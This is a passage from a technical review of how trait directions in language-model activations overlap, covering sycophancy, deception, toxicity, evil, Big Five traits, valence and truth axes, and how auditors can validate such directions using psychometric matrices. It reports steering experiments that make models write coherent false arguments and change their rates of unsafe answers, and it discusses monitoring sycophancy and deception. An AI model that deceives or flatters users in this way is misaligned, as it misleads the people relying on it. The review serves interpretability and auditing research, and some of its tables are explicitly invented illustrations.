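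In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much harder other baselines are to beat. They built a direction against sycophancy from 128 pairs of examples in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was fully random, and the second was random within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. For the third, they randomly swapped the positive and negative labels within pairs before averaging.

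| Comparison directions | Spread of cosines with the real direction (standard deviation) | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% |

A quarter of the shuffled directions closely resemble the original, even though shuffling should destroy the trait. This happens because the individual pair differences already lie largely along one line. Random signs make most of the differences cancel, both along that line and across it, so the average becomes much shorter but keeps roughly the same proportions. Once scaled back to length one, it often lies close to the original line, pointing either way. Luo and colleagues predict the spread from the proportion of a typical pair difference that lies along the average direction. That proportion was 0.606 here, close to the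 measured spread of 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce the spread, because the number of pairs cancels out of the calculation.

The two harder baselines test different things, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains for a similar pair of controls. A random direction that matches the spread of the activations tests whether any typical direction would give the same result. Fitting a direction to shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure would produce that result without the trait.

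To apply the second test to sycophancy and toxicity, an auditor would shuffle the sycophancy labels several hundred times, compute a direction from each shuffle, and record its cosine with the toxicity direction. If many of these cosines are above 0.3 or below −0.3, a cosine of 0.3 with the real labels may show only that the sycophancy examples vary in ways that overlap with the toxicity direction. The auditor should report the whole distribution of shuffled cosines, because their size depends on the data and the fitting method. In the *Reward Basis Decomposition* experiments, which fitted preferences instead of averaging differences, a direction refitted to randomly flipped labels had a cosine with the original direction of only 0.004 on one dataset and −0.011 on another.

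### Correcting for unreliable directions

Noise makes overlap look too small, whereas the artifacts described so far mostly make it look too large. A direction built from a limited number of examples is partly random, and the random parts of two directions don't line up. To measure this, Said and colleagues split their topics in half, built a sentiment direction from each half, and took the cosine between the two, averaged over 100 splits. This split-half agreement ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 for English across four models, but only 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. Classifiers still predicted sentiment in Yoruba better than chance, so a working classifier does not guarantee a stable direction.

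Psychologists correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and the same formula works approximately for cosines. If two trait directions have an observed cosine of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, the corrected cosine is 0.60/√(0.75 × 0.80), or 0.77. In the earlier algebra, this correction raises the shared fraction of each direction from 60 to 77 percent.

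That calculation assumes that the reliabilities describe directions built from as many examples as the ones being compared. If 0.75 and 0.80 measure agreement between directions built from half the examples, while the 0.60 comes from the full samples, the auditor should first adjust the reliabilities with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). This raises them to 0.86 and 0.89 and gives a corrected cosine of 0.69. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. Directions that share neutral examples also share errors, which inflate the observed cosine, and the correction would inflate it further.

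A raw cosine can look moderate even when it is close to the highest value that the noise allows. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) gives an example from a speech model. The researchers built emotion directions from recordings by ten speakers and compared directions from one half of the speakers with those from the other. The cosine between the two halves' angry directions was 0.65, and the cosine between anger in one half and surprise in the other was 0.60. If surprise is about as reliable as anger, correcting for noise raises the cosine between them to about 0.92. Using different speakers for each direction also removed the effect of shared voices, which accounted for roughly a third of the similarity between emotions in the full data. Auditors of text models can similarly build one trait's direction from half of the questions and the other trait's from the rest.

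High reliability doesn't show that a direction measures its trait. The Yoruba direction that measured sentence length was more reliable than any English sentiment direction.

### The main dimensions of 240 traits

An appendix to *The Assistant Axis* contains the broadest survey of trait directions. The researchers used the persona-vector recipe on 240 traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each trait, they generated 2,400 answers under prompts that encouraged it and 2,400 under prompts that discouraged it. They kept the trait only if enough prompt pairs moved the judge's score by at least 50 points out of 100. They then ran principal component analysis on the trait vectors.

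It took four dimensions to capture 70 percent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. If the 240 directions had been unrelated and equally long, it would have taken about 168. So the trait directions overlap heavily, but no single dimension accounts for 70 percent of the variance in any model. These counts don't show exactly how much the first dimension captures, which in Gemma and Qwen could be anything from 17.5 percent to nearly 70 percent.

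In Gemma and Qwen, the first component contrasts regulated traits with reactive ones, with calm, methodical and conscientious at one end and edgy and mercurial at the other. In Llama it looks more like agreeable against antagonistic, with diplomatic, supportive and earnest at one end and flippant, petty and bitter at the other. Traits have similar positions along this component across the models, with correlations above 0.81 for every pair and 0.93 between Gemma and Qwen.

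Llama's version of the component could be read as a good-versus-bad axis, but Gemma's and Qwen's fit that reading less well. Gemma's reactive end includes whimsical and goofy, which few people would call bad, and Qwen's regulated end includes solemn and serious, which aren't really virtues. The researchers propose that the component separates traits expected of an AI assistant from traits its developers would discourage. That explanation fits all three models better than good versus bad.

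Qwen's third component is harder to reconcile with a single axis. It runs from benevolent, forgiving and empathetic at one end to cynical, callous and esoteric at the other. If one direction accounted for most of how the model represents good and bad character, benevolence and callousness should be among the traits closest to it. The traits closest to the first component instead concern composure, though benevolence and callousness may also vary somewhat along it. In Geng and colleagues' smaller Qwen model, intellect and warmth also required separate components.

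Each trait has its own discouraging prompts, so the traits are not all compared with one shared neutral set. A weaker version of that problem could remain. A model told not to be petty or bitter will probably answer much as it usually does, so the negative examples for many bad traits may all resemble the default assistant. For good traits such as conscientiousness, the positive examples may resemble it instead. Both would add the same assistant component to the vectors, with opposite signs, and help make that component the largest. Post-training did not necessarily create this component, though, because the components for roles were nearly identical in Gemma's base model.

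### Ten personality vectors and a claim of orthogonality

*PERSONA* applies the same recipe to the two poles of each of the Big Five personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some vectors for different traits are far from orthogonal, although the paper describes the ten vectors as "approximately orthogonal" (nearly at right angles). Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, calm and careless −0.71, and nervous and careless 0.60. By the earlier formula, a cosine of 0.75 means the shared part is about 1.7 times as long as the specific part.

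The researchers argue that the overlap does little harm in practice. When they steered with the nervous vector at a strength of 2, a judge's score for nervousness rose by 83.8 points, from 13.0 to 96.8. The score for carelessness rose by 15.4 points, from 2.8 to 18.2, which is 18 percent of the increase in nervousness. At half that strength, the figure was 24 percent (7.7 points against 32.6), so the ratio depends partly on the steering strength.

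Even so, steering with the nervous vector raises carelessness less than the cosine would suggest. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding twice the nervous vector moves the activations along the careless direction by 1.2 times the length of the careless vector. That raised carelessness only to 18.2, while adding the careless vector once, a smaller shift in that direction, raised it to 83.8. Most of the careless vector's effect must therefore depend on the part it doesn't share with the nervous vector. This counts against a shared axis that drives both traits, but the two vectors could still share an axis that doesn't drive them.

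A second experiment held the outgoing vector fixed and varied the compassionate one. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness changed by about 5 points for each unit of steering near the baseline. The researchers treat those two traits as orthogonal, so the result provides little evidence about pairs that overlap. The most similar pair, calm and dependable, is hard to test by adding either vector, because the unsteered model already scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable. Subtracting works better, since steering against each trait separately lowered calm to 54.8 and dependable to 68.9. But the researchers don't report whether subtracting calm also makes the model less dependable.

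The extraction method also affects the overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also studied the Big Five, but used regression to find directions in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted the trait scores of 406 fictional characters. The directions for different traits overlapped little. When they instead took the direction of greatest variance for each trait, the directions tended to align and appeared to carry no information about the traits. Regression can give little weight to a large component that doesn't help predict a trait, so it can separate traits whose average activations overlap. The regression result shows that the traits can be distinguished from the model's activations, but they may still share a large component.

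Three of the large cosines in *PERSONA* have the signs expected from a good-versus-bad axis. Calm has a positive cosine with dependable and a negative one with careless, and nervous has a positive cosine with careless. The cosine of 0.64 between outgoing and careless does not fit this axis, because people usually regard being outgoing as a good quality. All four cosines fit the regulated-to-reactive contrast in Gemma and Qwen, which has calm and dependable at one end and nervous, careless and outgoing at the other.

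The researchers also tested how each vector affected safety, using a standard set of harmful requests. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3 percent of them. Steering toward carelessness raised this to 29.1 percent, but steering toward nervousness lowered it to 21.1 percent. If the cosine of 0.60 between the two vectors reflected a shared badness, we would expect both to make the model less safe. However, the changes are small and come from a single model.

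## Crossing traits with methods in one matrix

Most of the overlaps measured so far are between directions for different traits that researchers built with the same method. Some of that overlap may come from the shared method, and controls for length, refusals or style address only the confounds an auditor has thought of. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score depends on both. To separate the two, they proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

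### Four kinds of entry and four criteria

The table has four kinds of entry, because any two measures can share only the trait, only the method, both, or neither.

| Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example with trait directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | Two sycophancy directions from separate halves of the same prompts |
| Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | Sycophancy from prompts and sycophancy from stories |
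| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | Sycophancy and deception, both from prompts |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Sycophancy from prompts and deception from stories |

For convergent validity, two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to justify further study. Discriminant validity has three criteria. First, a same-trait correlation should be higher than the correlations of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method. Second, it should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. This is much harder to achieve, because sharing a method can itself raise correlations. Third, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix. If deception correlates more strongly with toxicity than with sycophancy under one method,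 it should do so under the others too.

Most of the tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did badly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the rating and the test of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

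Another of Campbell and Fiske's examples resembles the search for a general evaluative axis. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their fathers and toward their bosses correlated at 0.64, which might suggest a general attitude toward authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a general attitude in these data. But the checklist was quite unreliable, which would have lowered its correlations with any other measure.

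### Choosing methods for activations

An auditor might cross three traits (sycophancy, deception and toxicity) with three sources of examples. The first-person method is the persona-vector recipe, in which the model acts out the trait or its opposite. The story method uses fiction in which a character shows either one. The transcript method uses real conversations labeled by people. Each combination of trait and source gives one direction, for nine in total. The auditor then scores a common set of answers along all nine directions and correlates the scores, with answers taking the place that people have in psychology. A table of cosines between the directions would also work.

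Each source has its own confounds. A model told to deceive may write theatrically, fictional liars speak in the style of fiction, and labeled transcripts may differ in topic. An overlap across all three sources is therefore less likely to come from any one confound.

Running two algorithms on the same examples doesn't give the same protection. If the flattering answers in a contrast set are longer than the others, difference of means and regression can both pick up length, and their directions will agree partly for that reason. Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between the most similar methods possible, and validity as agreement between the most different ones. Agreement between two algorithms that share a contrast set is closer to reliability.

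Different sources are never completely independent. All nine directions come from one model, usually at one layer, and another model may have written both the prompts and the stories. Anything the methods share raises every correlation, including those between measurements of the same trait. This is why Campbell and Fiske compared the correlations with one another instead of judging each by its size.

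What counts as a method also depends on the auditor's purpose. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats traits and methods as equally meaningful, since the difference between two contexts may itself be worth knowing. A model could conceivably represent its own flattery of a user separately from a courtier's flattery of a king. If the first-person and story directions for sycophancy differed, one or both might be poor measures, or sycophancy might not be a single trait in the model. An auditor who cares only about the model's own conduct could drop the stories, but would then need a second first-person method, such as records of the model giving in to users without being told to.

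### A worked example

The correlations below are invented. S, D and T stand for sycophancy, deception and toxicity, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for first-person prompts, stories and transcripts. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | S1 | D1 | T1 | S2 | D2 | T2 | S3 | D3 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
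| D1 | 0.71 | (0.88) | | | | | | | |
| T1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | (0.91) | | | | | | |
| S2 | **0.64** | 0.47 | 0.43 | (0.85) | | | | | |
| D2 | 0.48 | **0.59** | 0.54 | 0.68 | (0.83) | | | | |
| T2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | **0.66** | 0.67 | 0.73 | (0.87) | | | |
| S3 | **0.58** | 0.45 | 0.42 | **0.58** | 0.44 | 0.42 | (0.82) | | |
| D3 | 0.43 | **0.53** | 0.55 | 0.43 | **0.53** | 0.48 | 0.68 | (0.80) | |
| T3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | **0.62** | 0.40 | 0.49 | **0.64** | 0.67 | 0.72 | (0.86) |

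These directions pass the convergent criterion. The nine bold figures run from 0.53 to 0.66, so directions built from very different examples largely pick out the same answers as sycophantic, deceptive or toxic. An auditor who saw only these figures would probably be satisfied with the directions.

The rest of the table is less reassuring. Correlations between different traits within one method run from 0.67 to 0.76, all above the highest correlation between a trait and itself across methods (in bold). Sycophancy and deception, for example, correlate at 0.71 when both directions come from first-person prompts. Deception also fails an easier test, because its direction from transcripts correlates more with toxicity from prompts (0.55) than with deception from prompts (0.53). The directions do meet the criterion of a consistent pattern, since in every part of the table deception and toxicity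 correlate most strongly and sycophancy and toxicity most weakly.

Measures that share neither trait nor method correlate at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.60 for those that share only a trait and 0.70 for those that share only a method. If the effects of trait and method add up, about 46 percent of the variance in a typical score is common to all nine directions, 24 percent comes from the method, and 17 percent is noise or specific to one direction. The trait accounts for only about 13 percent, so someone monitoring sycophancy with one of these directions would mostly be measuring other things.

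The common 46 percent might be a general sense of badness that the model uses for all three traits, but the table can't establish that. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar problem with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor. They called this factor uninterpretable because it could reflect skills common to both subjects or features common to both kinds of question, such as the multiple-choice format. In the invented example, prompts, fiction and transcripts also share a feature, because deceptive examples from any of them are usually worse in general than honest ones. Crossing these methods therefore doesn't remove this confound.

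Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to add more varied methods and more independent traits. An auditor could add directions for formality, which is neither good nor bad, and for patience, which is good. If the common component is valence, formality should correlate at about zero with the three bad traits across methods, and patience should correlate negatively with them. If formality also correlated with them at 0.46, the common component could not be valence.

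Human measures rarely meet all of these criteria either. The best data Campbell and Fiske found were ratings of 124 clinical psychology students by the students themselves, their teammates and the assessment staff. Assertiveness was among the most valid of the 22 traits, yet students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were (0.48) than of how assertive they were (0.46). An auditor shouldn't reject a trait direction over one exception of that size.

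### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Comparing entries one by one becomes tedious in a large matrix. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio summarizes how separate two traits are in one number. It divides the average correlation between the two traits across methods by the geometric mean of each trait's average agreement with itself across methods. In the invented table, sycophancy and deception correlate at 0.45 on average across methods, sycophancy agrees with itself at 0.60, and deception at 0.55:

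0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.55) = 0.78.

The ratio is 0.68 for sycophancy and toxicity and 0.88 for deception and toxicity. It estimates how strongly the two traits would correlate if the auditor could measure both without error. It works like the correction for unreliable directions, but uses agreement between methods instead of agreement between halves of the data.

Researchers usually accept two measures as distinct if the ratio is below 0.85, though some allow 0.90. Sycophancy and deception meet the 0.85 standard. A ratio clearly below 0.85 is some evidence that the two sets of directions don't all measure exactly the same thing. But two traits that correlate at 0.78 still share about 61 percent of their variance, and at the threshold they would share 72 percent. The ratio also leaves out every correlation between directions built by the same method, such as the 0.71 between sycophancy and deception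 from first-person prompts. An auditor who has only one method for each trait faces this same-method overlap.

A ratio above the threshold also doesn't prove that the directions are poor. Deception and toxicity might actually occur together in the answers, so the auditor would need to compare their 0.88 with the correlation between the two traits in human ratings or in behavior.

The threshold comes from survey research, where the "methods" are often separate questions in one questionnaire and therefore similar. Anything the methods share pushes the ratio toward 1. For example, adding 0.10 to every correlation in the calculation raises the ratio from 0.78 to 0.82. The ratio also assumes that all measures of a trait are equally good, and *HTMT2* proposes a revised version for cases where they are not.

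In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different things. How low is enough depends on the traits and on the use, but every study in their review of three journals treated it as a yes-or-no question. An auditor would do better to report the ratio, with an interval from resampling the examples, than a pass.

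### A general factor in ratings of depression interviews

Language models' ratings of text can show a general factor. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied dialogues about depression with real and simulated patients. Five judging protocols based on language models rated whether each dialogue contained enough information to assess each of nine symptoms, such as poor sleep or guilt. The symptoms served as traits and the protocols as methods, with 560 real or simulated participants.

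Ratings of the same symptom by different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for ratings of different symptoms by the same protocol. On average, the ratings therefore meet the demanding criterion that the invented trait directions fail. After Xu and colleagues subtracted each participant's average from that participant's ratings, the same-symptom correlation fell to 0.62 and the correlation between different symptoms to −0.07.

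Centering removed whatever raised or lowered all of a participant's ratings together. Some of this shared variation was probably real, since some dialogues cover most symptoms and others hardly any. The data also came from seven sources that collected or wrote their dialogues differently. Before centering, different symptoms correlated at 0.51 among the Chinese dialogues, which came from five of the sources, but at only 0.05 among the English ones, which came from two. A judge may also have marked every symptom as assessable because a dialogue seemed informative overall, and centering would remove that effect too. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

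Centering alone can produce the slightly negative correlation. It makes each participant's ratings sum to zero, so a high rating for one symptom forces others down, and even nine unrelated symptoms would correlate at about −0.1. Xu and colleagues caution readers about the negative value, which doesn't mean that information about one symptom crowds out information about another.

An auditor could do the same with trait directions by subtracting each answer's average score across the traits. If the correlations between traits then fell sharply while those between methods measuring the same trait stayed high, the directions would contain both a general component and something specific to each trait. The auditor would still have to find out what the general component was, as in the dialogues. The EviDial figures come from ratings of text, not from activations, so they are not direct evidence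 about whether a model has an evaluative axis.

### Halo effects in the judges

The halo effect is a kind of method variance in which the rater is the method. In a particularly clear example from Campbell and Fiske, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated at only 0.10. The ratings of intelligence also correlated as highly with measured effort as with measured intelligence (0.46).

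Language models that grade answers could affect trait directions in the same way. Suppose a judge gives hostile answers high deception scores because it rates them poorly overall. If researchers keep only the answers with high deception scores, they will keep too many hostile ones, and the deception direction will contain some hostility. If the same judge later grades answers steered with that direction, its scores may rise for both traits, partly because it doesn't separate them well.

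Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The five protocols in the EviDial study agreed unanimously on 73 percent of the ratings. Their participation ratio, which measures how many independent dimensions their votes contain, was only 1.40. This could mean that five judges supply little more information than one, but Xu and colleagues show that accurate judges with independent mistakes would produce a similar ratio. Five judges who each made independent mistakes 5 percent of the time would have a ratio of 1.38, because they would nearly always agree on the truth.

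To check whether judges are right, researchers need cases with known answers. Xu and colleagues edited dialogues so that the evidence for a symptom changed in a known way, for example by having the speaker take back a complaint. Human annotators recovered the intended result 80 to 92 percent of the time. Individual judges from a newer panel of Gemini, Qwen and Claude models did so 4 to 28 percent of the time. These errors show that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, though they don't measure halo directly because they concern the handling of evidence.

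A direct test for halo would copy the comparison between peers' ratings and objective measures. An auditor could have one judge score both sycophancy and deception, then have a separate judge score each trait. If the scores correlated less with separate judges, the drop would estimate the halo specific to a single judge. This comparison would miss any halo that all the judges share, so detecting that would require a measure that involves no judge.

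### How much of the matrix researchers have filled

Complete matrices are uncommon even in psychology. Rönkkö and Cho found 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity in the journals they reviewed, and only one used the multitrait-multimethod approach. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske found that researchers usually published only part of a matrix, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method. Much of the work on trait directions is also partial. *PERSONA* and *The Assistant Axis* compare many traits using one method, while Braun computes cosines between directions for the same behavior obtained with different prompt formats.

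Some researchers have applied the matrix, or its criteria, to what models write. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine evaluation metrics by the trait they measure and how they vary the prompt. For instance, its table assigns paraphrasing and translation to the trait of instability, and prompts about contested questions to the trait of coverage. Each way of varying the prompt appears under only one trait, so the table has no entries for different traits measured by the same method.

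*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity in questionnaire answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The questions covered the usefulness and ease of use of online product recommendations, and intentions to buy. All the models met the criteria except Llama 2, which fell short on convergent validity. However, each model saw its earlier answers when giving the next, so some of the agreement between similar questions may come from the model staying consistent with itself.

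Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested activation directions for one trait using substantially different methods. They built three vectors for evil in the OLMo-3 base model, one from descriptions of a character called Alex and what he would do in a given situation, one from short dialogues in which Alex speaks next, and one from stories. They then steered with each vector on all three kinds of text. The table shows how much each vector raised the judge's score for evil, which was between 1 and 2 out of 100 without steering.

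| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every increase was statistically significant except the one from the dialogue vector on stories. The story vector worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did. In a second model, Apertus-8B, each vector's effect relative to the others was largest on the kind of text it came from, so the method mattered more in that model.

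This is evidence that the vectors have similar effects, but their directions agree only moderately, with all cosines between them below 0.5. Some of the difference may be noise, because only 14 percent of the dialogue pairs and 28 percent of the story pairs passed the judge's filter, compared with 72 percent of the descriptions. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. Steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

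The experiment fills in only the same-trait half of the matrix. A vector for general badness could also have raised the evil score on all three kinds of text, so we can't tell from these results whether the vectors represent evil specifically or something broader. The researchers kept to one trait because writing prompts for the additional formats took considerable human effort.

They also crossed all four of their traits with two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gives the layout of a full matrix. Vectors for the same trait had cosines of at least 0.93 across judges. But both sets used the same prompts, and the judges only decided which answers to keep, so by Campbell and Fiske's definition this agreement is much closer to reliability than to validity. It suggests that quirks of a single judge had little influence on these vectors, but it could not reveal a halo effect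 shared by both judges.

The most useful next step is probably to build dialogue and story vectors for impoliteness, whose vector changed in parallel with the evil vector during pretraining. Evil vectors from different formats had cosines of about 0.43 to 0.48 when the researchers used a different judge for each vector in a pair. If evil and impoliteness had a cosine of 0.6 within one format, the format would affect the vectors more than the trait does. If they had a cosine of 0.45 even across formats, the vectors would offer little reason to treat them as separate traits.

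## Finding an evaluative axis in what the model judges good, true or pleasant

Valence is one candidate for the component that trait directions share. To test this, an auditor needs an evaluative axis built from material that contains none of the traits, because an axis built from evil and harmless answers would overlap with the evil direction whether or not the model represents valence.

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an older language model, with actions people approve of toward one end and actions they condemn toward the other. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction mostly captured positive versus negative sentiment in a range of models. Ablating it removed 76 percent of the above-chance accuracy on a test using film reviews. Nearly half of that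 loss came from ablating the direction only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the sentiment so far.

Sentiment and moral approval are different, so an axis for one might be a poor substitute for the other unless the model represents both with the same direction.

### One axis for value, sentiment and truth

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models use a common direction, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for its opinion on 175 statements about 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A (support) or B (oppose), or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, then ran principal component analysis on those from 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about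 as many as it opposed.

At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3 percent of the variance and correlated 0.89 with the model's decisions. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. The researchers chose this layer because the first components from the two answer formats were most similar there (correlation 0.76).

They then steered along this axis on tasks they hadn't used to build it. Steering toward the "support" end made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It also made the model favor the better word in pairs such as honest and deceptive, but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as banana and apple.

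For comparison, the researchers built a valence axis from the model's classification of words as positive or negative, and a truth axis from its true-or-false judgments of claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b". Projection scores on the original axis correlated 0.964 with scores on the valence axis and 0.995 with scores on the truth axis. Osgood's evaluative dimension of people's judgments also included both good–bad and true–false.

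These two correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. The vectors correlated at only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth, and for vectors with this many entries the correlation is usually close to the cosine. The scores agree better because, when the model checks alphabetical order, its activations probably differ mainly between "right" and "wrong", and any two axes that separate those groups will give nearly the same scores. With a cosine of 0.64, the scores would correlate at 0.995 if the activations varied 12 times as much along the truth axis as along the part of the original axis perpendicular to it.

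Squaring the vector correlations suggests that about 41 percent of the original axis's squared length lies along the truth axis and 31 percent along the valence axis. Both correlations are lower than the 0.76 correlation between the two answer formats for the same opinions. The three axes therefore share a large component but are not the same axis. Across the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, the vector correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth.

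### Agreement as a rival explanation

The shared component may encode agreement instead of goodness. In every task used to build these axes, the good end was also the affirmative one (support, positive or right), so the model may be representing that it is about to say yes, whatever the question.

Lu and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the axis encodes a particular answer token, because they used A and B for opinions, M and N for headlines, and digits for the ratings. But their prompts never reversed the meaning of the answers, so A always meant support, M meant positive, and 9 was the favorable end of the scale.

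The word pairs come closest to a control, because they involved no yes-or-no question and the researchers varied which word came first. But in about a third of the valenced pairs, such as correct and incorrect, the worse word is the better one with a negative prefix. A push toward affirming things might favor the better word in those pairs too.

The alphabet task provides some evidence for the agreement reading. Gemma-2 9B gave the right verdict 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Scores along the axis separated the claims it called right from those it called wrong with an AUC of 1.000, but separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.706. (AUC is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.) In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's answers better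 than they predicted whether the claims were true.

Qwen2.5-72B was the exception. Only 78 percent of its answers were correct, yet the scores predicted the truth with an AUC of 0.999 and the model's answers with an AUC of 0.938. Agreement alone can't explain that result, because the scores mostly matched the truth even when the model answered wrongly.

Asking whether items are bad, as well as whether they are good, would distinguish between the two readings. In this invented example, a model judges good and bad items, and half of the questions take each form. The table gives the average projection score in each case.

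| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Bad item | −0.6 | −1.8 |

Good items score 2.6 higher than bad ones on average, and yes answers score 1.2 higher than no answers. An experiment with only the question "Is this good?" would include just the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 3.8. All of that difference would appear to come from goodness, although nearly a third of it comes from agreement.

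This matters especially for sycophancy, which often consists of agreeing with the user. If the reference axis contains agreement, a sycophancy direction will overlap with it for reasons unrelated to good and bad. Removing the axis from the sycophancy direction would then remove part of the trait.

Lu and colleagues also found that steering along the axis changes both the model's reasoning and its verdict. They asked the model to explain step by step whether two words were in alphabetical order and then to answer. When they steered it toward the wrong answer, it often wrote a false premise that supported that answer, such as "i" coming before "h". Steering at full strength against the truth made the odds of such a coherent but false argument, relative to sound reasoning, about ten times higher than without steering.

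Steering also changed the model's arguments on factual questions. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasized their differences when steered toward "no" and their taxonomic relationship when steered toward "yes". In all eight models, steering against the truth on such questions made coherent false arguments more likely. The axis therefore affects more than the final word. But a push toward agreeing or disagreeing with a claim would produce the same arguments, so these experiments don't show that the axis encodes goodness.

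### A valence axis from nine stories

Researchers can avoid the problem of agreement by having the model read text without asking it to judge anything. For *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine very short stories for this purpose. Eight each evoke one emotion (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy or tenderness), and the ninth is a neutral account of waiting in line at a post office.

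A language model wrote 50 paraphrases of each story. The researchers recorded the last token's activation at the second-to-last layer and averaged it over the paraphrases to get one vector per story. They used the first principal component of the nine vectors as the valence axis. It explained 41 to 58 percent of their variance across the 14 models. The researchers used no labels for which emotions are pleasant, except that they used joy to decide which end of the axis to call positive.

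In Qwen3-4B, scores along this axis separated positive from negative film reviews in the standard SST-2 dataset with an AUC of 0.832. The paper also lists 0.799 and 0.857 for two other sets of film reviews, 0.927 for tweets and 0.938 for Yelp reviews, though some of these may come from related Qwen models. A random direction reached about 0.51 on SST-2. An axis built from the same stories with nonsense in place of the content words reached about 0.52, so the result depends on the stories' meaning, not their format. It is unclear how close the axis comes to a trained classifier, because the paper gives both 0.837 and 0.951 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labeled reviews.

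The axis did not match human judgments in every model. The researchers compared its scores for descriptions of 28 video clips with how pleasant people had found the clips. The correlation exceeded 0.85 in seven models (six sizes of Qwen3, and Mistral-7B), was between 0.65 and 0.83 in four others, and was below 0.3 in three older, smaller models.

Radwan and colleagues then tested how much of the sentiment information in Qwen3-4B lies along the axis. A probe trained on the full activations classified SST-2 reviews with an AUC of 0.909. After they removed the axis, a newly trained probe reached 0.907. The drop was tiny, though larger than the drop from removing random directions.

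Directions other than this one contain nearly all the information a probe needs to classify the reviews. If the model represented valence along this direction alone, the new probe would have performed at chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. Some of the information in the other directions may not strictly be valence. A probe can learn from the labels that words such as "dull" and "masterpiece" predict a reviewer's verdict, without using any general representation of good and bad.

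A model may still depend on the axis when it runs. A follow-up study, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), removed a similar axis at every layer and measured accuracy on the same reviews.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 99% |

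The last column is calculated with 50 percent as chance, so the results can be compared with the 76 percent that Tigges and colleagues reported. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average in each model. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. A better one would be directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the valence axis.

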